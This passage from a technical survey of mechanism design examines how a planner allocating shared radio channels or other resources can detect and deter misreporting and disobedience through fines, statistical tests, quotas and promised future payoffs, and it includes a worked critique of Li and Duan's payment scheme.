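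The punishers therefore visit good channels more often. In the example, each of them goes to channel 1 with probability 0.47. A selfish user finds it free with probability 0.53² = 0.28 and earns 0.225 there on average, and at most 0.21 on any other channel. The punishment thus lowers that user's reward by at least 0.175 a round. Boursier and Perchet prove that no user can then gain more than order log *T* by breaking the rule. Punishing also hurts the punishers, and Boursier and Perchet leave to future work whether users would want to carry out the punishment once it was due.

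If a channel can be worth different amounts to different users, a user can also gain by pretending to have stronger preferences than it does. Suppose its favourite channel is worth 0.5 to it and the next best 0.4. It can behave exactly as if its favourite were worth 1 and all the others nothing, and a rule that seeks the highest total value will then give it the favourite. No rule can come close to the best assignment and also be robust to this pretence, even if users see every collision and every channel's quality.

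Boursier and Perchet set a less ambitious target, in which users pick channels one after another in random order and so have no reason to lie about their preferences. To punish a cheat, the other users must still know roughly what each channel is worth to the cheat. By the paper's formula, the punishment works for three users on four channels if, for each channel, every user's value is within about 14 per cent of a common value. A's 0.9 and B's 0.8 for channel 1 are well inside that range.

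### False alarms, delay and deterrence

A spoiled message proves that somebody interfered. Most evidence is weaker, and a designer who acts on it will sometimes punish the innocent.

Suppose the planner in the running example cannot see which channel B uses, but learns whether A's messages on channel 1 get through. If B obeys, A fails only when the channel fails, which happens 10 per cent of the time. If B joins channel 1, A also loses half the draws, so it fails 55 per cent of the time. The planner excludes B for good after a certain number of failures in a row, and B knows A's results. As before, B earns 0.30 by obeying, 0.40 by disobeying and 0.20 outside.

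| Failures in a row before exclusion | Average rounds before the planner excludes an obedient B | Average rounds before it excludes a B that always disobeys | Smallest δ that deters B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 110 | 5.1 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 11.1 | 0.997 |

With perfect evidence, a discount factor δ of 0.5 would be enough to deter B. If a single failure by A leads to exclusion, disobeying raises B's risk of exclusion from 0.10 to 0.55, which deters a moderately patient user. If the planner waits for two failures in a row, B can disobey just after A has succeeded. B is then excluded only if A fails in that round and fails again by chance in the next, while B is obeying. Waiting for the second failure adds only three rounds to the average delay in catching a user who always disobeys, but because B can choose when to disobey, the threat deters it only if it is much more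 patient.

With δ = 0.99, B would gain 10 more from taking part than from leaving if there were no false alarms. Excluding B after two failures reduces this gain to 5.3 because of the risk of a false alarm. Excluding B after three failures would leave a gain of 9.2 if B obeyed, but B would not obey under that rule, so the planner must give up nearly half of the gain to secure B's obedience.

### Limiting false alarms over an unlimited future

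Whatever number of failures the planner chooses, an obedient B will eventually suffer that many in a row. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this. The players agree to choose actions at random with fixed probabilities, and they see one another's actions but not the probabilities behind them. They cooperate until a statistical test finds enough evidence that somebody has deviated, and then punish forever. Capitaine and colleagues compare this to anti-doping authorities, which track an athlete's blood values over time and impose a sanction when innocent explanations become too unlikely.

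Their test also works for A's failures. The planner keeps a score that starts at 1. After each round, it multiplies the score by the ratio

$$\frac{\text{estimated probability of what happened, based on earlier rounds}}{\text{probability of what happened if B obeys}} .$$

After *t* rounds with *k* failures, the estimated probability of a failure is (*k* + 1)/(*t* + 2). If A fails in the first round, the score becomes 0.5/0.1 = 5. If A fails again in the second round, the score rises to 5 × 0.667/0.1 = 33. A success in the first round would have lowered the score to 0.56.

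If B obeys, the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality (1939) then implies that the score's chance of ever reaching 1/γ is at most γ. A planner who excludes B when the score reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of excluding an obedient B, however long the arrangement lasts. If B always disobeys, the planner excludes it after about six rounds on average, nearly as fast as under the rule of two failures in a row. With *N* users to watch, the threshold has to be *N*/γ to keep the chance of excluding any obedient user at most γ.

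Waiting for evidence raises the patience that deterrence requires. Let *v* be a player's payoff from cooperating, $\bar u$ the most it can get in a round, $\underline u$ its payoff under punishment and τ the longest average time to detection. The condition that Capitaine and colleagues derive is

$$\delta^{\tau}\ \ge\ \frac{\bar u-(1-\gamma)\,v}{\bar u-\underline u}.$$

If detection is immediate and there are no false alarms, this is the basic deterrence condition from earlier. B can get at most 0.40 while A obeys, so the right side for B is 0.575 if γ = 0.05. If detection takes six rounds, δ must then be at least 0.91.

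The formal guarantee is looser than this calculation suggests, because it allows a player to gain up to γ + ε per round on average by deviating, where ε is the size of the deviations the test may miss. With γ = 0.05, that is more than half of the 0.10 a round that B gains by taking part. Setting both γ and ε to 0.005 would reduce the allowance to 0.01 a round, a tenth of B's gain, but the proven upper bound on the average time to detection would then exceed two million rounds.

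The guarantee also covers only players who deviate in the same way from the first round onwards, and B could do better by first building up a good record. After 1,000 obedient rounds with the expected 100 failures, the score is about 0.02, and the estimated probability of failure has settled at 0.1 and moves slowly. If B then starts to disobey in every round, the score takes about 80 rounds to reach 20. A user with δ = 0.95 would not disobey at the start, because it would gain less from six rounds of extra payoff than it would lose by exclusion. After 1,000 good rounds, the same user would gain about 2.0 by disobeying and lose only about 0.03 from the distant exclusion.

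Capitaine and colleagues prevent this with another version, in which players judge each block of time separately so that a good record doesn't carry over. Players punish if the frequencies in a block differ from the agreed ones by more than some tolerance. No pattern of deviation can then gain a player more than a small amount, and the players are willing to carry out the punishment except after unlikely sequences of events. But every block brings a new risk of a false alarm, so even if everyone cooperates, the players will almost certainly end up punishing one another eventually.

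Longer blocks make false alarms rarer but give players more time to cheat. With three players, two actions and a tolerance of 0.1, the chance of a false alarm in a block of *L* rounds is at most 12·exp(−*L*/200). This bound is 8 per cent for 1,000 rounds and 0.05 per cent for 2,000. But a player can take its most profitable actions early in a block and still match the required frequencies by the end. The proof bounds the gain from this at 3(1 − δ^*L*) per round. With 2,000 rounds, δ has to be above 0.99998 to keep this bound below 0.1.

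In the channel example, both versions also require the planner to know how often A fails when B obeys. If channel 1 deteriorates and works only 70 per cent of the time, the planner's score reaches 20 in about 30 rounds, and the planner excludes B even though B has done nothing wrong. Like the honest users in Boursier and Perchet's proof, the planner has failed to tell a bad channel from a busy one.

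### Quotas on reports

False reports leave different evidence from disobedience. When the designer controls the allocation, participants can cheat only by misreporting. A designer who knows how often each report should occur can check for this by comparing the expected frequencies with the actual ones.

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) builds a general mechanism on this idea. In one of its examples, two people must repeatedly choose between options *a* and *b*. Each person prefers one of them, either strongly (by 2) or weakly (by 1), and all four possible preferences are equally likely. The choice should go to whoever cares more, with a coin toss if they care equally. In a single decision, this rule fails because both would claim to care strongly. Over *K* decisions, the mechanism requires each person to report each of the four preferences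 exactly a quarter of the time.

Suppose a person favours *b* strongly in one decision (a value of 2) and weakly in another (a value of 1). Against an honest opponent, a strong claim wins with probability 0.875 and a weak claim with probability 0.625. Honest reports are worth 0.875 × 2 + 0.625 × 1 = 2.375, while swapping them is worth 0.625 × 2 + 0.875 × 1 = 2.125. Two strong claims would be worth 2.625, but the quota does not allow them.

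The quota also forces honest people to misreport some preferences, because preferences rarely divide into exact quarters. On average, a person would have to misreport about 7 per cent of 100 decisions and 0.7 per cent of 10,000. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that this share shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*, where *K* is the number of decisions. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, found that one bound on the number of forced misreports was too tight, but the theorem holds with a looser bound.

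A person who is as honest as the quota permits gets close to the intended payoff whatever the others do, provided the mechanism also checks groups of three or more people for coordinated reports. Everyone therefore gets approximately the intended payoff in every equilibrium, which is a stronger result than the existence of one honest equilibrium.

### The lie that frequency tests cannot catch

A frequency test cannot detect a lie that only rearranges honest reports. If a participant says "high" on some low occasions and "low" on equally many high ones, the totals are the same as under honest reporting. Doval and Smolin's result about long records, described earlier, has the same limit, so the designer has to make sure that participants don't gain from such swaps.

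In Jackson and Sonnenschein's mechanism, participants don't gain by swapping reports, because the rule the designer wants to carry out is already efficient. A swap leaves the others facing the same mix of reports, so it doesn't affect their average payoffs. If it made the liar better off, the designer could have built the swap into the rule and helped one participant without hurting anyone else, which is impossible if the rule is efficient.

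This reasoning fails for impatient participants. In the earlier example of a priority lane, suppose a driver has δ = 0.9 and a fixed number of urgent claims. She could use a claim today for an ordinary trip, worth 1, and go without it on a later urgent day, worth 5. She gains from this if the urgent day is at least 16 days away, because 5 × 0.9¹⁶ is about 0.93. The operator would still see the correct number of urgent claims. Quotas over many rounds therefore work only if δ is close to 1.

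The reasoning also fails if a participant can predict what the others will say. *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information* (Escobar and Toikka, 2013) gives the example of two firms that want the one with the lower cost to make each sale, always at the monopoly price. Firm 1's cost is either low or high, and firm 2's is either medium or very high, so firm 2 should sell only when its own cost is medium and firm 1's is high. Each period, each firm's cost stays the same with probability *p* and otherwise switches. If both firms report honestly, firm 2 makes a quarter of the sales.

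Firm 2 can instead report a medium cost whenever firm 1 reported a high cost in the previous period, and a very high cost otherwise. It still reports each cost half the time, so it meets its quota. But if *p* = 0.9, firm 1's cost is usually still high when firm 2 reports a medium cost, so firm 2 makes 45 per cent of the sales. If the price is 10 and firm 2's possible costs are 4 and 8, its average profit rises from 1.5 to 1.8 per period.

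Escobar and Toikka catch this lie by testing frequencies separately for each combination of the firms' previous reports and the other firm's current report. After firm 1 has reported a high cost and firm 2 a very high one, an honest firm 2 should report a medium cost one time in ten, but the scheming firm does so every time. Once it fails the test, the mechanism ignores its reports and uses random ones drawn with the correct probabilities. This is milder than exclusion, and it protects the honest firm, which faces the same pattern of reports as it would with an honest rival.

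### When the designer does not know the frequencies

All these tests require the designer to know how often each report should occur. *Online Allocation and Learning in the Presence of Strategic Agents* (Yin, Agrawal and Zeevi, 2022) considers a planner who doesn't know this. The planner hands out *T* items one at a time to *n* participants, each of whom must receive a fixed share, and tries to give each item to someone who values it highly. The participants' values are independent draws from the same unknown distribution.

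Suppose two participants' values are uniform between 0 and 1 and each should get half the items. If both report honestly, each item goes to the one who values it more, and each participant earns *T*/3 in total. One of them can instead report 1 whenever its value is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. It then gets every item it values above 0.5 and earns 3*T*/8, 12.5 per cent more. The two participants' combined payoff falls from 2*T*/3 to 5*T*/8.

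Since everyone's values come from the same distribution, the planner can compare each participant's reports with everyone else's. For every number *x*, it calculates the share of the participant's reports that are at most *x* and the corresponding share of the others' reports. If the largest gap between the two shares exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time, the planner concludes that somebody is lying. In the example, half of the liar's reports are 0 and half are 1, so the gap approaches 0.5.

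A participant can gain by winning more items now or by misleading the planner about the distribution. Yin and colleagues show that both gains are small for anyone who passes the test. The first part of the proof covers every way of rearranging reports. Items go to high reports, so a participant with a limited number of high reports does best by using them on the items it values most, which is what an honest one does. With probability at least 1 − ε, a liar's total gain is at most of order

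$$\sqrt{nT\log(nT/\varepsilon)},$$

which becomes negligible per item as *T* grows.

The gain from lying becomes negligible very slowly. With ε = 0.05, the threshold is so lenient that the test could not catch even the liar in the example before about 86,000 rounds. With the constants in the proof, the bound on the gain from lying exceeds an honest participant's total payoff until *T* reaches roughly 200 million. A planner could use a stricter threshold in practice, at a greater risk of false alarms.

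The punishment is also crude. A failed test ends the allocation for everyone, so honest participants lose the remaining items too, while a liar that has already received its full share loses nothing.

### Making later allocations pay for honesty

A planner can avoid tests altogether by reducing a participant's future allocations when they report a high value. Promised-utility accounting, described earlier, does this, and *Multiagent Mechanism Design Without Money* (Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun, 2019) analyzes its performance with several participants.

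Suppose two participants have values uniform between 0 and 1, and the item goes to the higher report. Someone who reports *r* wins with probability *r* if the other is honest. The planner lowers that participant's promised future payoff by an amount worth *r*²/2 today. A participant with value *x* then has an expected payoff of *xr* − *r*²/2, which is highest at *r* = *x*. If the value is 0.6, reporting honestly gives 0.18 and claiming 1 gives 0.10. In a second-price auction against the same rival, a bid of *r* would cost *r*²/2 on average, so the lost future allocations exactly replace the expected payment.

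The planner keeps its promises about future payoffs by weighting the reports. A participant that has often claimed high values has a smaller promised payoff and a lower weight, so it may later lose to a rival that reports a lower value. Over time, the weights diverge and some items go to a participant that doesn't value them most. When a participant's promised payoff gets close to zero, the planner ignores reports and allocates items by lottery until it has kept its promises.

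Balseiro and colleagues prove that in their promise-based mechanism, honesty is exactly optimal in every round, after any history, if the others are honest. With two participants and discount factor δ, the loss of total value compared with a planner who knows everyone's values is of order 1 − δ, and no mechanism can do better. When they adapt Jackson and Sonnenschein's quotas to this setting, the loss shrinks no faster than √(1 − δ). Ignoring constants, the loss at δ = 0.99 is 0.01 with promises and 0.1 with quotas. The planner running the promise-based mechanism has to know the distribution of values, share the participants' δ and keep its promises indefinitely.

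### Participants whose reports should change

Quotas need frequencies that stay stable over a long time. Chassang and Kapon (2022), in *Prior-free dynamic allocation under limited liability*, drop this assumption by reintroducing limited payments. They consider a public body that repeatedly allocates something like land or loans to people who can pay only out of what their projects earn. The body charges each person for the cost their claims impose on the others. If someone falls behind on payments, the body ignores their claims with rising probability, but it soon considers them again once they resume paying. Honesty is then approximately optimal, and a run of bad luck doesn't exclude anyone permanently.

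User B's reports don't have stable frequencies either, because its estimate of channel 1 is a running average that settles as B learns, rather than a fresh draw each round. If B's estimate is 0.8 and it always reports 0.7, no quota can detect the lie, because an honest B could also report 0.7 forever.

If the channel is equally good for everyone, the planner could compare B's reports with A's and C's, as Yin and colleagues do. But honest users who have tried a channel only a few times often disagree by as much as a liar would. Suppose A succeeds in nine of ten tries but reports seven successes to lower its pivot payment. Even if the channel's true quality is 0.84, one honest user in five would report seven or fewer successes in ten tries.

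## Checking reports and actions together: a mechanism for shared channels

A planner that has seen only ten tries of a channel can't tell a lie from bad luck, so its payments should not reward lying. The payments in the running example, 0.6 from A and 0.1 each to B and C, come from a mechanism that Li and Duan designed for users who care about the future. They claim it makes honesty and obedience best for every user in the long run. A large fine does deter disobedience, but both A and B can gain by lying about their estimates and then following the planner's recommendations.

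### Why selfish users waste good channels

In Li and Duan's model, a far-sighted user sometimes leaves the channel that looks best today in order to learn about another one. Suppose a user expects *r* per round on its current channel, after allowing for sharing, and has tried that channel *c* times and an empty one *c′* times. It switches if its estimate of the empty channel is above a threshold that lies between *r* and

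$$r-\frac{(c-c')(1-r)}{c'(c+1)}.$$

B expects 0.267 on crowded channel 1, which it has tried ten times. If B cared only about today, it would move to an empty channel it had tried five times if its estimate there were above 0.267. If B were almost perfectly patient, an estimate above 0.20 would be enough. But B has tried channel 2 fifteen times, so it has less to learn there than on channel 1. It would therefore need an estimate slightly above 0.267 to move to channel 2, and it stays on channel 1.

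Li and Duan again measure the waste by the price of anarchy, this time dividing the best plan's total payoff by the total when users choose for themselves. With *N* users and channels worth μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …, they find that it is

$$1+\frac{\mu_2+\dots+\mu_N}{\mu_1}.$$

In the worst case, users care only about the current round and start out believing that channel 1 is worth more than *N* times as much as any other, when all the channels are nearly perfect. Everyone stays on channel 1, and one message gets through per round instead of *N*. The ratio is close to *N*, so it grows without limit as the number of users increases, but it can't exceed 3 for three users. In the running example it is 1.3/0.833 = 1.56.

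The loss can be so large only because the users never learn that the other channels are good. If they knew every channel's value, they would all stay on channel 1 only if no other channel were worth more than μ₁/*N*. The best plan would then yield less than twice the total they get by sharing channel 1.

Li and Duan also prove that a planner who can only share, hide or selectively disclose information can't guarantee any limit on the loss. In their worst case nobody has tried the other channels, so the planner has nothing useful to disclose. In the running example the planner knows what channels 2 and 3 are worth, but telling the users wouldn't make them switch, because 0.2 is less than the 0.267 that B and C get in the crowd.

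### Four steps in every round

Li and Duan therefore combine recommendations with money. In every round, the planner goes through four steps:

1. It asks each user for its estimate of every channel, the number of times it has tried each one, and the channel it would choose if left alone. It pools the estimates and works out which *N* channels the users should occupy.
2. If a user would choose a channel outside this set, the planner recommends an empty channel in the set and pays nothing.
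3. If several users would choose the same channel, the planner charges the one with the highest estimate for sole use of it. It pays the others to move to the empty channels in the set, and for each of these it picks the user who would lose least by moving there.
4. It observes which channel each user actually chose and fines anyone who disobeyed. The fine compensates the user whose channel the offender took.

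In the running example, all three users name channel 1, and the planner wants them on channels 1, 2 and 3. Let *n* be the number of users in the crowd and *x* the highest estimate among them. The user who keeps the channel pays

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,x,$$

and a user who moves to a channel that it values at *y* receives

$$\frac{x}{n}-y.$$

With *n* = 3 and *x* = 0.9, these formulas give the payments of 0.6 and 0.1 and leave everyone with *x*/*n* = 0.30. The planner keeps 0.4, the sum of B's and C's estimates of the channels they move to. The planner can't run a deficit here because users can't report estimates below zero.

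The formula also keeps B obedient after bad news. Earlier calculations fixed B's payment at 0.10. Under Li and Duan's formula, the planner raises the payment to 0.15 when B's estimate of channel 2 falls to 0.15, so B still gets 0.30.

Li and Duan claim that users are honest and obedient under this mechanism and do at least as well as without it, and that the planner never loses money. The price of anarchy falls to 1, and users learn as quickly as they would if a planner knew all their results.

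### B's reward today and its rewards later

To prove that a user like B obeys, Li and Duan compare its immediate reward and its future rewards separately. B gets 0.30 today if it obeys and 0.40 if it joins A on channel 1, so without a fine it would prefer to disobey. Li and Duan set the fine far above 1, the most a channel can yield in one round, so B takes a net loss today if it disobeys.

There are two cases in the later rounds. If channel 2 disappoints B, the planner keeps topping up its payoff to 0.30. If channel 2 turns out to be so good that B would choose it unpaid, it is worth more than 0.30 to B. An obedient B with δ = 0.9 can therefore expect at least 0.9 × 0.30/0.1 = 2.7 from later rounds. If B insists on channel 1, the planner charges it two thirds of B's own estimate in each later round. That leaves B at most 0.8/3 = 0.267 a round, or 2.4 in total, so obeying is better for B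 in the later rounds as well as the current one.

The second comparison applies only if B keeps disobeying. The planner's four steps use only the current round's reports and choices, so B could join A once, obey from then on, and get 0.30 in every later round. A reviewer applying the one-shot deviation principle would check this deviation. Only the fine, which B pays in the same round, deters it, so obedience in this mechanism doesn't depend on future losses.

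To impose the fine, the planner has to know who used which channel. Li and Duan suggest that a spectrum manager can monitor signals on all channels and that a navigation service can follow drivers by GPS. Where the planner can't observe choices, they propose relying on reports from users who suffered collisions. But those users receive the fine as compensation, so they would have a reason to report collisions that never happened.

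### What the simulations measure

In one of Li and Duan's simulations, eight users shared twelve channels for 500 rounds with δ = 0.95. One channel worked 98 per cent of the time and the others between 8 and 22 per cent, and every user started with an estimate of 0.5 for each. Li and Duan measured learning error as the Euclidean distance between a user's estimates and the true values, divided by the number of channels and averaged over the users. After 500 rounds, this error was still above 0.05 both when users chose for themselves and when the planner hid information from them. With the mechanism, it was below 0.02 by round 250.

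These figures make the estimates look more accurate than they were because of how Li and Duan divide by the number of channels. A learning error of 0.05 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.17 per channel, and 0.02 to about 0.07. The learning error started at 0.11.

A second simulation compared total payoffs for two to ten users on twelve channels, over 2,000 rounds and 50 runs. The users initially believed that channel 1 was worth 0.99 and every other channel 0.05. In one version, every channel was actually worth at least 0.92 and δ was 0.05, so the first round had 95 per cent of the weight. With ten users, the best plan then yielded more than ten times as much as selfish play. This is slightly more than should be possible, because ten users on channel 1 share 0.99 a round and the ten best channels together yield 9.58, or 9.7 times as much. Random variation in the simulated results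 may explain the excess.

In the other version, δ was 0.95 and most of the channels were worth about 0.24. The users explored without prompting, and the ratio for ten users was only about 2. With the mechanism, the ratio was close to 1 in both versions, which is almost automatic because the simulated users report honestly and follow the planner's recommendations. The simulations show how much a planner can gain from such users, but no simulated user tries to profit by lying.

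### Users who lie and then obey

Li and Duan argue that a fine for disobedience also deters misreporting, because a user who disobeys must have misreported its estimates. But a user can misreport and still obey. The paper also argues that a false report can't raise what a user expects to get from its recommended channel. That is true of the channel itself but not of the payment, which depends on the user's own report.

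Suppose B reports 0.10 instead of 0.20 for channels 2 and 3. Under the formula, the planner pays it 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 to move. B obeys, gets 0.20 from the channel and ends up with 0.40, the same as it would have earned by joining A if there were no fine. The planner sees that B followed the recommendation, so it collects no fine. If B reported 0, it would end up with 0.50.

A can also cheat by reporting 0.81 for channel 1. It still has the highest estimate, but it pays only 0.54 and ends up with 0.36.

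| Reports | A's net payoff | B's net payoff | C's net payoff | Planner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| B reports 0.10 for channels 2 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A reports 0.81 for channel 1 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Both lies | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

B's gain comes from the planner, while A's comes from B and C, because the planner calculates their payments from A's report. In every row, each user still does at least as well as in the crowd, and the planner still makes money. Each lie is profitable when the other users are honest, so it contradicts the claim of incentive compatibility as Li and Duan define it.

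These lies raise a user's payoff immediately and don't lower it later, so patience doesn't make users more honest. With δ = 0.9, B gains a total of 1.0 by lying in every round.

A can profit from underreporting without knowing the other users' estimates. Suppose A thinks that the higher of B's and C's estimates is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9. If A's report is too low to win channel 1, another user gets it, and the planner pays A a third of that user's estimate to move. A's best report is then 0.82, which earns it 0.327 on average instead of 0.30. Similarly, bidders in an auction where winners pay their own bids do best by bidding less than the item is worth to them.

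The false reports also make the planner's estimates less accurate. If each user has tried channel 3 fifteen times with three successes, B's report of 0.10 lowers the pooled estimate from 0.20 to 0.167. As long as B is the only user of channel 3, B reports every new result from it, and the estimate drifts further towards 0.10. The fast learning in the simulations depends on honest reports.

These formulas and arguments come from the paper's preprint. A journal version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Mobile Computing* in 2025, and there seems to be no published correction.

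### Honest and obedient at the same time

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, review the conditions that Myerson set out in 1986 for honesty and obedience over many rounds. In each round, participants report what they did last time and what they have just observed, and the planner recommends an action to each of them. Let *h* be everything that a participant knows when it is about to report or act. If it has been honest so far, the mechanism must satisfy

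$$E[u(\text{always honest and obedient})\mid h]\ \ge\ E[u(\sigma')\mid h]\quad\text{for every other plan }\sigma'.$$

A plan σ′ can combine lies and disobedience in any way and over any number of rounds. Checking honesty for obedient participants and obedience for honest ones doesn't cover all these plans. Suppose a worker knows whether her project is good or bad. If she reports that it is good, her employer asks her to work, which costs her 1, and pays her 3 for a success. If she reports that it is bad, the employer tells her to rest and pays her 1. A bad project succeeds half the time if she works and 40 per cent of the time if she doesn't. The expected payoffs of a worker with a bad project are:

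| | Obeys | Disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 1.0 | 0 |
| Reports a good project | 0.5 | 1.2 |

She gains only from the double deviation, in which she claims that the project is good and then doesn't work. This saves her the cost of effort and still gives her a fair chance of getting the 3.

Li and Duan's mechanism fails a simpler test. Their fine deters every plan in which B disobeys, whether or not it has lied, but B can still gain by lying and then obeying.

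*Information design in multistage games* (2023) restates the usual requirement that participants be truthful and obedient if they have been so in the past, which allows a participant that has already lied to go on lying. Sugaya and Wolitzky mention a stricter version by Robert Townsend (1988), in which participants report their whole history in every round, as in Kakade and colleagues' proof, so a reviewer can check one breach at a time. B's running averages and number of tries contain everything relevant about its history, so its reports already meet Townsend's requirement. The reviewer could have found both lies by checking a single round.

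Asking only for honesty and obedience can be too restrictive. Sugaya and Wolitzky give an example in which one participant is willing to punish another only if he believes she did something that was also bad for her, in circumstances that only she can observe. If she had done it, she would lie to avoid the punishment, so the planner's recommendation to punish could not convince him that she had. The planner can solve this by sometimes promising her in advance to ignore her report, which leaves her no reason to lie. This promise is a message other than a recommended action. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that no such message is necessary if there is only one participant, or if participants have only private information or only hidden actions. It is also unnecessary in the channel example, where the planner does the punishing.

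### Repairing the payments

The simplest repair uses Li and Duan's assumption that each channel is equally good for everyone. The planner could drop the payments, keep the fine and assign the three best channels at random in each round. Each user would expect a third of the total whatever it reported, so it would want the planner to find the best channels and have no reason to misreport. By its own estimates, B would expect (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.40 a round, compared with 0.30 under Li and Duan's mechanism, because the planner would no longer keep any money. The fine would still be necessary, because if B were assigned to channel 2, it could double its payoff by joining channel 1. A user less patient than the planner might still misreport to reduce exploration, because it values the resulting information less than the reward it gives up today.

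If the channels suit some users better than others, random assignment wastes part of their value, and users can gain by misrepresenting their preferences. The planner could instead use the pivot payments. A's payment of 0.6 would then depend only on B's and C's reports, so A would save nothing by reporting 0.81. The planner could also give each of the three users a fixed 0.10 per round, whatever they reported. A would then end up with 0.40, B and C with 0.30 each, and the planner would keep 0.30. B would gain nothing by reporting 0.10 for channels 2 and 3.

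The planner has to choose the fixed amount without using the reports. In this example, any amount between 0.067 and 0.20 leaves B and C at least as well off as in the crowd without costing the planner money. The limits of the pivot mechanism described earlier still apply, so the planner needs the fine to stop B from joining A, and one user's results must not be evidence about another's payoff.

**Checking reports against outcomes.** If the planner can see which messages get through, like the server in the Rennes trial, it can calculate the running averages itself. B can then no longer claim failures that didn't happen, but it can cause real ones by spoiling its own messages. Suppose the planner keeps Li and Duan's payment formula and B has 3 successes in 15 tries. If B turns its next success into a failure, it loses 1 today and its average becomes 3/16 instead of 4/16. This raises its payment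 by 0.0625 in the next round and by a little less in each round after that. The extra payments are worth 0.40 in total if δ = 0.9, so B has no reason to do this. If δ = 0.99, they are worth 1.66, and B gains by spoiling the message.

A planner who can't see participants' choices or results must rely on their reports. In *Collaborative Learning under Strategic Behavior*, Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) study participants who all face the same bandit problem and occasionally send their estimates to a coordinator. The coordinator shares the pooled results, so each participant is tempted to leave the exploring to others. To prevent this, the coordinator tests the reported estimates statistically and imposes penalties that, on average, are negligible for honest participants and grow without limit for those who explore too little or misreport.

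Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that exploring as agreed and reporting honestly is an equilibrium. Each participant's regret is then lower than if it learned alone, by a factor of the square root of the number of participants. With nine participants, for example, each has a third of the regret. In an experiment based on film ratings, participants who explored too little had lower regret, but their penalties were larger than this gain.

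The proof covers only lies that shift a participant's estimates by a constant amount, not lies that vary with what the participant has observed. For a single exchange of reports, Krishnamurthy and colleagues work out all the equilibria. Participants never explore too little in any of them, but they could all shift their estimates by the same amount. Participants in their setting gain nothing by coordinating on such a shift, but users B and C would gain from one under Li and Duan's payments, because the planner pays each of them more if both report that the empty channels are worse than they are.

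## Keeping participants in when their outside options change

A user that never lies or disobeys can still leave. So far, B's outside option has been fixed at 0.20 a round, but another network might improve its service, or B might learn that its own channel is poor. Whether B stays depends on when it compares staying with leaving and what it knows then.

### Four dates for the same comparison

Participants can compare taking part with their outside option before they learn anything, once they know their own private information, at the start of each round given everything that has happened so far, or after each round's result. An arrangement can look worthwhile at one of these points but not at the next.

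Suppose an arrangement lasts two rounds and the outside option is 0 in each. The participant loses 1 in the first round and gains 3 in the second. With δ = 0.9, the arrangement is worth −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 at the start, and after the first round the gain of 3 is still to come, so the participant joins and stays. The arrangement fails only the strictest test, which requires a payoff of at least 0 in every round. If the gain comes first, the total at the start rises to 2.1, but the participant takes the 3 and leaves.

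Now suppose the second-round payoff is either 7 or −1, each equally likely, so it still averages 3. Participants who learn the payoff after the first round will join, then leave if it is −1. Those who know it before joining will stay out if it is −1, because both rounds together are worth −1.9 to them.

| Payoffs | Before learning anything | After learning own information | After every history | In every round |
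|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, then 3 | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| 3, then −1 | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| −1, then 7 or −1, with the news after round 1 | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| −1, then 7 or −1, with the news before joining | holds | fails | fails | fails |

Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design*, call a mechanism *overall* individually rational if a participant who has not yet learned anything expects to do at least as well by joining as by staying out. They call it *dynamic* individually rational if, after every history, the participant expects to do at least as well by staying as by leaving. Their method finds the designer's best mechanism under either condition when there is one participant and only a few rounds. Without either condition, a designer who can charge money has no best mechanism, because charging more is always better. For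 long horizons, they prove that guaranteeing much more than seven eighths of the designer's best possible payoff is computationally intractable.

### Promises that are good on average

A participant who now expects −1 has no reason to stay, even though the promised payoff averages 3. Because participants can avoid the loss of 1 by leaving after bad news, joining is worth 2.15 to them instead of 1.7. If the payoffs are payments from the designer, the designer pays the difference. A designer who wants everyone to stay could pay 6 after good news and 0 after bad news, which still averages 3 and gives nobody a reason to leave.

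Outside options can change as well. Suppose that from tomorrow another network will permanently offer B either 0.10 or 0.40 a round, each equally likely. The average of 0.25 is below the 0.30 B earns with the planner, but B will leave if the offer is 0.40. If the planner can see the offer, it can keep B by paying an extra 0.10 a round in that case. If only B sees the offer, B will claim it is 0.40 even when it is 0.10.

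Staying in a mechanism can itself reduce a participant's payoff. *Computation of Optimal Dynamic Mechanism with Participation Requirements*, by Belloni, Chen and Sun, models a supplier who uses up a fixed amount each period to continue the partnership. If listening for the planner's messages lowered B's payoff by 0.05 a round, this would have the same effect as raising its outside option from 0.20 to 0.25, so B would be harder to deter.

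### Bonds and entry fees

Participants who can pay in advance are easier to deter. Suppose B hands over a deposit *D* at the start of each round and gets it back at the end unless the planner has caught it disobeying. With *g*, *q* and *L* as before (the gain from a breach, the chance that the planner notices, and the loss per later round), B has no reason to disobey if

$$g \le q\left(D+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,L\right).$$

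Suppose *g* = *L* = 0.10. If the planner notices every breach, a B with δ = 0.4 disobeys when there is no deposit, but a deposit of 0.04 is enough to prevent this. If the planner notices only a tenth of breaches, a B with δ = 0.5 has to deposit 0.90, which is three rounds' earnings.

An entry fee works less directly, because B can't get it back whatever B does. But the fee lets the planner offer better terms afterwards, which B would lose if excluded. If B has δ = 0.4, paying 0.167 to join and then earning 0.40 a round instead of 0.30 leaves it as well off as before, and it gains nothing by disobeying.

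Many participants have no money to pay in advance, so the designer can't take anything from them. Economists call this constraint *limited liability*. The planner could hold back part of B's earnings instead, but this doesn't help in the first round, when B has earned nothing. Suppose the planner skips B's first payment and adds just enough to the later ones to make up for it. If B's δ is 0.4, obeying forever is still worth 0.50, and disobeying in the first round is still worth 0.53. The delay makes disobedience less attractive only from the second round onwards.

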